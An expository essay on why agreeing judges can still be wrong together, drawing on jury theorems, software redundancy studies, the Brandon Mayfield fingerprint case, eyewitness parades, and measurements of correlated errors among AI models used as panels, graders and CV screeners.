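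Dietrich and List define the ideal vote as the one that the best possible interpreter of the evidence would cast without knowing the truth. They assume that each juror casts this vote with a probability above one half. By Condorcet's reasoning, a large enough jury will then almost certainly reach the ideal verdict. But that verdict is wrong when the evidence is misleading, so as the jury grows, its error rate approaches the probability that the evidence is misleading.

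Suppose the evidence is misleading in 5 percent of trials, and each juror interprets it ideally 80 percent of the time. Each juror is then wrong 23 percent of the time, mostly from misinterpreting good evidence. The next table compares majorities of such jurors with those of jurors who have the same error rate but err independently.

| Number of jurors | Error rate, independent errors | Error rate, common evidence |
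|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 13% | 14% |
| 11 | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| 101 | less than 0.0001% | 5.0% |

The difference is very small with three jurors, so a researcher who studied only small juries might conclude that Condorcet's premises were accurate enough. The researcher's estimates for large juries could then be wrong by a factor of more than 50,000.

More skilful jurors would not lower the limit. If each interpreted the evidence ideally 95 percent of the time, a jury of three would have an error rate of 5.7 percent, but no jury, however large, would get below 5 percent. In earlier models, where jurors follow opinion leaders or belong to schools of thought, dependence usually slowed the majority's approach to certainty but did not stop it, as long as the correlations were not too high.

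The limit exists because the evidence stays the same as the jury grows. If each new juror brought an independent piece of evidence, such as a view of the crime scene from another angle, Condorcet's conclusion could still hold. But jurors may usually use only what they learn in the courtroom. Other panels can gather new evidence. A second doctor who reads the same scan can correct the first doctor's misreading, but if the scan itself is misleading, a different test would be better.

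### Cases of varying difficulty

Judges can also err together because some cases are harder than others, even when the evidence would not mislead an ideal observer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the consequences in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, written for NASA. Engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of a program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Estimates of the benefit often treated the versions' failures as independent, as engineers do with failures of worn-out machine parts.

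Eckhardt and Lee imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is. If two programs are a random sample from this population, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives the joint failure rate. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, and the average of θ is the error rate p, so

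c = p² + Var(θ).

The two programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, when one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each show tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

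The effect is much larger for rare errors. Suppose 1 payment in 100 is difficult and misleads each checker 1 time in 10, independently of the others, while the other 99 never mislead anyone. Each checker still errs on 1 payment in 1,000. Two checkers both err on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 payment in 10,000. If their errors were independent across all payments, that rate would be p², or 1 in a million. The variance of difficulty adds the other 99 in a million. Three checkers all err on 1 payment in 100,000, which gives 100 wrong decisions a day.

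The next table shows what happens as the bank requires more checkers to agree, under each of the three assumptions about their errors. In the last column, all the checkers share one error in ten.

| Checkers who must agree | Wrong decisions a day, independent errors | Wrong decisions a day, varying difficulty | Wrong decisions a day, some errors common to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
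| 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,008 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 10 | 1,000 |

With two checkers, the last two columns are almost the same, and the correlation is about 0.1 in both. The bank could not tell from data on pairs which situation it was in. But it would need to know this to decide whether to hire a third and fourth checker, because each would prevent nine-tenths of the remaining errors if difficulty varies in this way, and practically none if all checkers make the same remaining errors.

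The last column is an extreme example of varying difficulty, in which a few cases mislead every judge. In general, the joint failure rate of k judges is the average of θᵏ. When k is large, θᵏ is negligible unless θ is close to 1, so a large panel's joint failures come from the cases that mislead almost every judge. The bank needs to know how often such cases occur.

Eckhardt and Lee give a larger example, in which they assumed a distribution of difficulty because they had little data. About 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the most difficult inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. A single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. With the assumed variation in difficulty, it takes 17 programs to reach that rate.

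Majority voting can increase errors on some inputs. If an input defeats 60 percent of programs, a program chosen at random handles it correctly 40 percent of the time, but the majority vote of a large random panel is almost never correct. This is Condorcet's theorem in reverse. More generally, *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if judges err independently once their common influences are held fixed, then as the panel grows, the majority's error rate tends to the probability that those influences make each judge more likely to be wrong than right.

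These cases also explain why Condorcet's premises of independence and competence are so hard to satisfy together. Votes are plausibly independent only among trials that are alike in everything that affects several voters, such as a lying witness. But among trials with a convincing liar, each voter may well be wrong more often than right, which would violate the competence premise. Competence is more plausible as an average over all trials, but then the votes are not independent.

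Large panels can still be worth having. Eckhardt and Lee prove that a majority is on average at least as good as a single program if hard inputs are suitably rarer than easy ones. For example, inputs on which 60 percent of programs fail must be no more common than inputs on which 40 percent fail. A jury theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia has practically the same condition for voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) summarise their own revised theorem as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups", which is much more plausible than Condorcet's conclusion.

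The variance formula describes an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might produce. A particular pair could do better, and might fail on entirely different inputs. Difficulty also depends on the population of judges. A payment that confuses people trained at one bank may be easy for people trained elsewhere.

### What agreement still shows

If errors are independent, agreement is very strong evidence. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by (1 − p)/p, so opposite votes cancel and only the margin between the two sides matters. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, attributes this result to Condorcet. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a majority with a margin of d votes is right with probability

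1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵈ).

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. When they split 8 to 6, the majority is right with probability 0.845. Two advisers who agree, with none disagreeing, would be right with the same probability.

If three payment checkers make independent errors, a unanimous verdict multiplies the odds in its favor by about a billion. If their errors are correlated, how much the verdict shows depends on why they err together and on the base rate. Suppose again that 1,000 of the day's ten million payments are fraudulent. How often are the three checkers right when they all call a payment fraudulent?

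| Source of the errors | Frauds that all three flag, per day | Honest payments that all three flag, per day | Share of unanimous alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 997 | 0.01 | 99.999% |
| Varying difficulty | 997 | 100 | 91% |
| One error in ten common to all | 997 | 1,000 | 50% |

An alarm from a single checker is true only 9 percent of the time, so agreement is informative in every row. But in the last row, three excellent checkers who all call a payment fraudulent are no more reliable than a coin toss. (The table assumes that each kind of error is equally common among honest and fraudulent payments.)

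When the checkers all call a payment honest, the bank can be much more confident. Even in the last row, they all miss a fraud only about once every ten days, among nearly a hundred million payments that they all clear. Most of this confidence comes from the base rate, because almost every payment is honest.

When jurors all see the same evidence, there is a limit to how much their agreement can prove, however many of them vote. In the example of the jury with a 5 percent chance of misleading evidence, suppose guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial. One vote to convict raises the probability of guilt to 77 percent, three unanimous votes raise it to 94 percent, and ten million would raise it only to 95 percent. If a court required 99 percent certainty, even a unanimous jury of any size could not justify a conviction on this evidence.

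Dietrich and List also show that, in a large jury of this kind, a unanimous vote implies practically the same probability of guilt as a vote split in the proportion expected from the jurors' skill. If 1,000 jurors each interpret the evidence ideally 80 percent of the time, 800 votes to convict already make it practically certain that the evidence points to guilt. Another 200 votes could add no information about whether that evidence is right.

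Unanimity is sometimes even weaker evidence than one would expect from correlated judges. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that when committee members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be a sign that the members share an error.

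## When human experts agree and are wrong

### The Brandon Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify it. An FBI laboratory examiner matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A retired examiner with 35 years' experience confirmed the match, and so did a unit chief.

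The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. When his lawyers challenged the match, the court appointed an expert from outside the FBI, who testified on 19 May that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left jail the next day, and the FBI soon withdrew its identification and apologised.

Four experts had agreed on the wrong man, although examiners rarely make this mistake. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (Luby, Mazumder and Junker, 2019) describes an FBI study in which 169 examiners wrongly matched prints from different fingers about 0.1 percent of the time, excluding comparisons they called inconclusive. If four such examiners erred independently, they would all wrongly match the same pair of prints about once in a trillion such comparisons.

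Their errors were not independent. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes several causes the experts shared. One was that all four compared the same two prints, which were unusually similar. As many as ten of the details that pointed to Mayfield were also consistent with Daoud's print.

A computer had found this resemblance by searching the FBI's records for the closest matches, so it was not just bad luck. The records covered more than 47 million people, but Daoud was not among them. Even if only one finger in 100 million resembled a given print this closely by chance, we would expect nearly five such resemblances among those people's 470 million fingers.

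An average error rate understates the chance of error on such a difficult pair. Luby and colleagues use a model in which difficulty varies between pairs of fingerprints, as it varied between inputs in the earlier model of programs. The logarithm of an examiner's odds of being right is the examiner's skill minus the difficulty of the pair. For an examiner who judges a typical pair correctly 99.9 percent of the time, this difference is 6.9. If another pair is 6.9 points harder, the same examiner is right only half the time, and four examiners of equal skill would all be wrong 1 time in 16.

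Spanish examiners compared the same prints and reported on 13 April that they did not match, so the similarity of the prints does not fully explain the mistake. The upper left part of the print from the bag looked nothing like Mayfield's finger. Under the FBI's rules, a single difference without a valid explanation excludes a match. The first examiner attributed that part of the print to a separate touch, perhaps by someone else. The unit chief accepted this explanation, although he later said the area had given him "heartburn from the get-go".

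The first examiner also reasoned in a circle. Once he had found about ten similarities, he began to see further details in the blurred print that were clear only in Mayfield's. The FBI's examiners believed they had found at least 15 matching points, and the court's expert counted 16. Points that an examiner finds by looking for them are partly a result of the conclusion they are meant to support, so even a long list of them is not a list of separate pieces of evidence.

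The experts also knew about earlier verdicts. Under the FBI's procedure, the second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match. The Inspector General could not establish whether he was biased, because he declined to be interviewed and left no record of his reasoning. The unit chief admitted that his respect for the first two examiners had biased his review. The court's expert, who had no FBI colleagues, reached the same conclusion, and the investigators gave this some weight. It is good evidence that the mistake did not require workplace pressure. But the court had asked him to review an identification that the FBI had already made, so he too knew the earlier verdict.

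The experts' agreement was also less complete than it appeared. At least two other FBI examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult for the time he had, and the other may have mentioned his concerns in passing. Neither completed an examination, so neither counted as a dissenter.

The Spanish examiners clearly disagreed with the match in their report, but two days later the FBI's laboratory said it was "absolutely confident", without first finding out why they disagreed. By then the FBI's examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case. They had not known this when they made the match, but the Inspector General concluded that knowing it probably made them less willing to reconsider.

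### Blind and informed second opinions

A second opinion is *blind* if the person who gives it does not know the first. Blindness stops the first opinion from influencing the second, but it does not remove other causes of error that the two experts share.

The FBI laboratory's record suggests that its second opinions were far from independent. The unit chief told the Inspector General that he had not had to resolve any disputes between examiners and verifiers since taking the post in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The Inspector General suggested that the first examiners may have been especially careful because they knew someone would check their work. That could explain why verifiers rarely found mistakes, but not why verifiers rarely made mistakes of their own that led to disputes.

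Luby and colleagues describe a study in which examiners wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of true matches. The prints that reach a verifier are probably easier, since a colleague has already found enough detail to declare a match. But even if blind verifiers made this mistake only a tenth as often, they would dispute seven or eight correct identifications in every thousand. An absence of disputes is therefore more likely if verifiers deferred to their colleagues or settled disagreements informally.

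After the Mayfield case, the FBI had new examiners recheck 16 earlier identifications without knowing the original conclusions. The examiners confirmed all 16. This was a better test, but a very small one. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 16 successes cannot rule out an error rate of 17 percent.

The same distinction arises in medicine, where two radiologists often read the same scan, a practice called double reading. Suppose that 1,000 scans show a cancer and that each radiologist, working alone, misses 100 of them. How many cancers both miss depends on how the second radiologist works:

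| How the second radiologist reads the scans | Cancers that both miss |
|---|---|
| Blind, with independent errors | 10 |
| Blind, but misses 40 percent of the cancers that the first missed | 40 |
| As in the row above, but accepts the first verdict without looking half the time | 70 |

The difference between 10 and 40 comes from the scans and the radiologists' shared training, so it remains even when the second radiologist doesn't know the first verdict. Knowing that verdict accounts for the difference between 40 and 70.

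Hospitals can easily count the cancers that only one radiologist reports, but those that both miss are discovered only later, if at all. In the second row, assuming independence would underestimate the number that both miss, because the cancers that the first radiologist found were easier than the ones he missed. He found 900 cancers, of which the second radiologist missed 60, or 1 in 15. The second also found 60 that the first missed. If the second had missed the same share of all the cancers that the first missed, both would have missed only about four, but the true number is 40. A study of double reading therefore needs to follow patients long enough to discover the cancers that both readers missed.

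A second radiologist who sees the first one's reading can look closely at a faint spot the first one marked, and may recognise a cancer that a blind reader would overlook. But this informed reader may be worse at noticing what the first one missed. Whichever method is more accurate overall, agreement is stronger evidence when the second reader was blind.

### When unanimity is evidence of bias

Agreement can be so complete that it should make people suspicious. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows how this can happen in a police identity parade, where witnesses try to pick out a criminal from a line of people that includes one suspect.

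The figures come from an experiment on eyewitnesses. When the culprit was in the lineup, witnesses identified him 52 percent of the time. When he was absent, 80 percent still picked someone. If those who picked chose at random from six people, about 13 percent of all witnesses would pick the innocent suspect.

Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the parade is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person in it who fits the description. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, whether he is guilty or not. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, and n witnesses all pick the suspect, then

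P(guilty) = (0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.133ⁿ + 0.02 × 0.9ⁿ).

The top line covers the ways a guilty suspect could receive n identifications, in a fair or biased parade. The bottom line adds the ways an innocent suspect could.

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Probability of guilt if bias is impossible | Probability of guilt with a 1% chance of bias | Probability that the parade was biased |
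|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 3% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% | 24% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 59% | 83% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 50% | 99.9% |

The probability of guilt is highest when three witnesses all pick the suspect, and it falls as more agree, because eyewitnesses are unreliable. Ten witnesses at a fair parade would all pick even a guilty suspect only about once in 700 parades, whereas at a biased parade they would all pick the suspect about once in three. Biased parades are rare, but they produce most of the cases in which ten witnesses agree.

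Some disagreement can therefore make the case stronger. With the same figures, if six of the ten witnesses pick the suspect and four do not, the probability of guilt is 99.6 percent. It is very unlikely that six witnesses would pick an innocent man at a fair parade, or that four would fail to pick the suspect at a biased one.

Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five witnesses, and ten witnesses are slightly less convincing than three.

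As the number of unanimous witnesses grows, the probability of guilt falls back towards its starting point of 50 percent but not below it, so their agreement isn't evidence of innocence. A parade that is almost certainly biased provides no information about the suspect. If there had been other evidence against him, the probability would fall back to whatever that evidence justified.

Gunn and colleagues also assume in their model that bias is all or nothing and affects every witness. They acknowledge that real parades may be slightly biased, and that the police might run the parade properly for some witnesses and badly for others. Ten witnesses at ten separately organised parades would be much more convincing than ten at one parade, because one police mistake could not mislead them all. The calculation must also include any witnesses who failed to pick the suspect. If the police mention only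 the ten who did, the witnesses seem unanimous because the police left out the others.

The most important assumption is that witnesses agree more readily when the parade is biased than when it is fair and the suspect is guilty. If good judges would nearly always agree on the right answer, agreement is no sign of bias. Suppose each judge is right 99.9 percent of the time under a sound procedure, and there is again a 1 percent chance that the procedure is biased and makes every judge say "guilty". The probability of guilt is then 98.9 percent after one guilty verdict and 99.0 percent after three or ten unanimous ones. The extra judges add almost nothing, as in the jury with common evidence, but they don't noticeably weaken the case.

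The four experts in the Mayfield case were more like these judges than like the eyewitnesses. Competent examiners usually agree about a true match, so their agreement was not suspicious. Thousands of verifications without a dispute are more like the agreement of the ten eyewitnesses, because fallible people working independently would sometimes have disagreed.

Gunn and colleagues find a precedent in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that sat with 23 judges in most capital cases, acquitted any defendant whom all the judges found guilty. According to the Talmud, this was because the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. To model the rule, the researchers assume that each judge convicts 75 percent of guilty defendants and 14 percent of innocent ones, or 95 percent of both if the proceedings are biased. With a 1 percent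 chance of bias, a unanimous guilty vote gives a 59 percent probability of guilt, while 17 guilty votes out of 23 give more than 99.9 percent.

This defence of the rule is ingenious, but it depends on every case being equally hard to judge. When the evidence of guilt is overwhelming, 23 honest judges will all vote to convict, and the rule would free the defendant. Judges who discuss a case also influence one another, as the researchers point out, and a judge who wanted a conviction could evade the rule by casting a token vote for acquittal. Surprising unanimity seems a better reason to investigate the procedure than to reverse the verdict.

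### Programs written separately

Experts can make the same mistakes even if they never see each other's work. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with computer programmers. N-version programming combines separately written programs by vote, and forms of it were already in use in aircraft and railway signalling. Two earlier experiments had counted an answer as correct whenever two programs agreed, so they could not have detected an error that both programs shared.

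Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students at two universities and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile at an incoming object. Every program had to pass its own set of 200 tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

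The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But they failed together much more often than their separate failure rates would predict:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Inputs expected if failures were independent | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | about 126 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | about 0.5 | 704 |

Two or more programs failed together ten times as often as expected, and three or more failed together more than a thousand times as often.

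Some programs failed on many of the same inputs. One from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of those and 613 others. The California program could therefore never have caught an error by the Virginia program, although the correlation between their failures was only 0.59.

Knight and Leveson trace many of the shared failures to ordinary gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give wrong results when a computer rounds numbers. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the task were hardest. Even the most experienced real-time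 programmer's program shared several faults with others.

The experiment set off a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise, that 200 tests were far too few, and that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

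In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as often happened in their experiment. The UCLA group had not published a statistical test of whether failures coincided more often than expected by chance. The programs for which it had published failure rates were much less reliable than the students' programs, although one set of test inputs may have been unusually hard.

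This seems to settle the main question in Knight and Leveson's favour. Their reply also cites a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a method close to the one at UCLA and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the study. Its co-authors included both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics.

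A stronger objection concerns how Knight and Leveson counted failures. They counted a three-program system as failing whenever two of its programs failed on the same input, even if the two gave different wrong answers. The critics pointed out that differing answers would at least reveal that something was wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has still failed. Who is right depends on what the system can do when its programs disagree. In the Swedish railway system, a disagreement turned the signals red, which was safe, but a missile defence system has no equally safe option.

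Even by the stricter definition, majority voting helped. The average failure rate fell from about 700 in a million for one program to about 40 in a million for three, although independent failures would have given about one in a million. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations that assume independence could make the method look much better than it was, not that it was useless. They also noted that their result came from one task and that the programs were at most about a thousand lines long. The question is topical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out.

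### Doctors who train with AI

Training can give people the same blind spots, so a teaching aid might make each person more accurate but make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. *Tool and tutor* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect among medical trainees learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans at a large teaching hospital in China.

In the first experiment, 336 trainees attended a lecture and then a short workshop on ten cases. Half of the trainees also saw the output of an AI system during the workshop, which outlined the suspicious spot, listed its main features and estimated the probability of cancer. Each trainee then judged 30 new scans, half of which showed cancer, with or without the AI's help. The researchers knew the right answers from surgery or three years of follow-up, so they could count the errors that trainees shared.

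They also calculated how often a majority of three trainees from the same group would have been right, although the trainees did not actually meet in threes. They then repeated the calculation as if the three had made their errors independently.

| When trainees had AI help | One trainee | Majority of three | Majority of three, if independent | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
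| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| While diagnosing only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |

Training with AI made trainees more accurate on their own, but their majority answers fell further short of the accuracy they would have reached if their errors had been independent. He and colleagues conclude that training with AI can make people's errors more alike, which makes a second opinion less useful.

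The evidence for this is fairly weak. A majority vote added almost as much for trainees who had AI only in training (2.3 percentage points) as for those who never had it (2.7 points). The researchers report a statistically significant difference in shortfall, but their test compares thousands of simulated committees drawn from the same trainees and 30 scans. Running more simulations could make even a tiny difference look significant without adding any evidence about other trainees or scans.

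On another of their measures, training with AI made the trainees' errors neither more nor less alike, once the number of errors is taken into account. For each scan that a trainee misread, the researchers counted how many of the other 83 people in the group had misread it too. The average was 47.1 for trainees who never had AI and 41.3 for those who had it in training. The second average would be lower even if nothing else had changed, because that group made fewer errors. If errors fell on scans at random, the averages would be about 27 and 24, so both groups shared errors about 1.7 times as often as they would by chance.

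The benefit of AI during diagnosis is much clearer. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans, or 83.3 percent. If all the trainees had accepted its verdicts, each trainee and every majority would have scored the same. Instead, they rejected about two-thirds of its wrong verdicts. Trainees who had AI at both stages were individually slightly less accurate than the AI, but their majorities were right 88.8 percent of the time. The majorities could beat the AI because the trainees did not all defer to it on the same scans.

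Trainees who had AI only while diagnosing were more accurate overall and raised fewer false alarms, but they caught only 71 percent of cancers, compared with 79 percent for trainees who never had it. In a screening programme, the additional missed cancers could outweigh the gain in accuracy, because a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. Trainees who had AI at both stages raised fewer false alarms than those without it and caught at least about as many cancers.

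In a second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group had the AI's help with the first 15 scans and none with the last 15. On those last 15, the group was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 77.8 percent for trainees who had never had AI, and the shortfall of its majorities was half as large. This group had seen the AI's verdicts while forming their own opinions, whereas trainees in the AI workshops had watched an instructor go through cases with the AI's output already on the screen. He and colleagues suggest that people who compare the AI's verdict with their own attempt end up with more varied ways of reading a scan. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how the trainees reasoned, and experienced radiologists may respond differently.

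## How often AI models make the same mistakes

AI models from different companies may have more in common than the trainees did. Their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models could easily learn the same misconceptions. Researchers can test this by putting thousands of questions to hundreds of models, which would be impractical with people.

### When two models are both wrong

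In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The AI company Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

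| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm overlapped more than they would have by choosing at random. The overlap expected from random choice differs between the two because Helm's questions have three wrong options each, while most of Hugging Face's have nine.

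When two of Meta's Llama models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time, probably because one is a version of the other that can also read images. But a Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Anyone who consulted both would have learned almost nothing from the second opinion.

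The wrong answers of more accurate models match more often. When two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong on the Helm leaderboard, they choose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74 percent. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the corresponding rise is only about five percentage points.

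Better models can still have fewer errors in common. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 250 of 1,000 questions and choose the same wrong answer on half of them, which makes 125 shared errors. Two stronger models might both be wrong on only 80 questions and choose the same wrong answer on three-quarters of them, which makes 60. But when both stronger models are wrong, their answers are less likely to differ, so comparing them is less likely to expose the error.

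Part of the overlap may come from the questions rather than the models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others. An accurate model rules out the obviously wrong options, so when it errs, it probably picks the most tempting one, as would a well-informed person. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because all the good models would be marked wrong for giving the same right answer.

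Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) also concluded that more capable models make more similar mistakes, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. According to Kim and colleagues, the measure used in that paper allows for each model's accuracy and uses the probabilities a model gives to all the options, not only its final choice. However, the evidence from the two studies partly overlaps, because both used data from Hugging Face's leaderboard.

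### Models that grade models and screen applicants

Developers often use one model to grade another. To see how shared errors affect the grades, Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's most accurate model on Helm as the answer key for all the other models. Each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

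Suppose the judge is right on 80 questions out of 100 and a weaker model is right on 60. The weaker model is right on 56 of those 80 questions and makes the same mistake as the judge on 12 of the other 20. The two therefore agree on 68 questions, so the judge gives the weaker model a score of 68 instead of 60. A perfect model would score only 80, because the judge would mark it wrong on the 20 questions the judge got wrong.

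In practice, a judge usually reads the other model's answer before grading it. It might then recognise a correct answer it would not have produced, or accept a persuasive wrong one, so the bias could be smaller or larger than in this test.

Goel and colleagues studied the same kind of favouritism, as well as a training method in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's answers. According to Gorbett and colleagues, the study showed that this method works less well when the two models are similar. That makes sense, because a model has little to learn from one that has the same knowledge and makes the same mistakes.

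Kim and colleagues also tested AI screening of job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that all advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. If every firm used the same model, 75 percent would get none.

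Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but far less than independent rankings would have. Shared errors do not account for all of the 20 percent, because any competent recruiter would turn down some applicants as unsuitable for the job.

In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Of the markets in which firms used AI, the best applicants did worst where every firm used the same model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. They did best where each firm used one of the latest models, even though those models' ratings were more alike than those of a random selection. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. ("Best" here depends on the researchers' own ratings of 450 pairs of CVs and jobs, which other recruiters might dispute.)

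In the simulation, applying to more firms also helped less when the firms shared a model. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli studied how much adding judges improves a panel of AI models. The panel had nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen for the same pair. By that standard, each model was wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the pairs.

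The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Kohli repeated the test on another set of sentence pairs and on two other tasks, choosing the likelier of two explanations and choosing the better of two AI responses.

| Task | Majority of nine right | Best single model right | Effective number of AI judges, out of nine | Effective number of people, out of ten |
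|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Better AI response | 92.7% | 95.5% | 2.0 | not measured |

In the main test, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right on 290 of them, or 90.9 percent. If judges with the same individual accuracy had erred independently, they would have been unanimous on only about 3 percent of the pairs, and 99.99 percent of their unanimous answers would have been right. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. On 22 of the 51, the judges disagreed about which wrong answer to give. On the other 29, they all gave the same wrong answer, so nothing in the verdicts indicated an error.

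Panels of people seem to have been worth about twice as much as panels of models, but the comparison probably overstates the people's advantage. For each pair of sentences, Kohli drew ten verdicts at random from the 100 on record instead of following the same ten people through the task, which hides any habits that particular people have in common. More importantly, the right answer was whatever most people chose, so a model was marked wrong if it correctly read a sentence that most people misread. The task of choosing the better AI response avoids this problem because its right answers do not come from a vote. The models' errors overlapped just as much on that task, but Kohli has no figure for people to compare them with.

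Kohli attributes only 7 percent of the panel's shortfall in the main test to some pairs being harder than others. That figure is probably too low, because he measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. A sentence can be hard for most AI models without being hard for people, and the models would then err together, as programs do on Eckhardt and Lee's difficult inputs.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. The three most strongly correlated pairs in the main test all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 models. With one of their methods, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted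 fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.46 and lowering the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

A panel cannot choose a right answer that none of its members gave, no matter how it combines their answers. Chen measured how often no model gives the right answer, using up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

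| Test | Questions | Questions every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Harder mathematics, open-ended | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Programming | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
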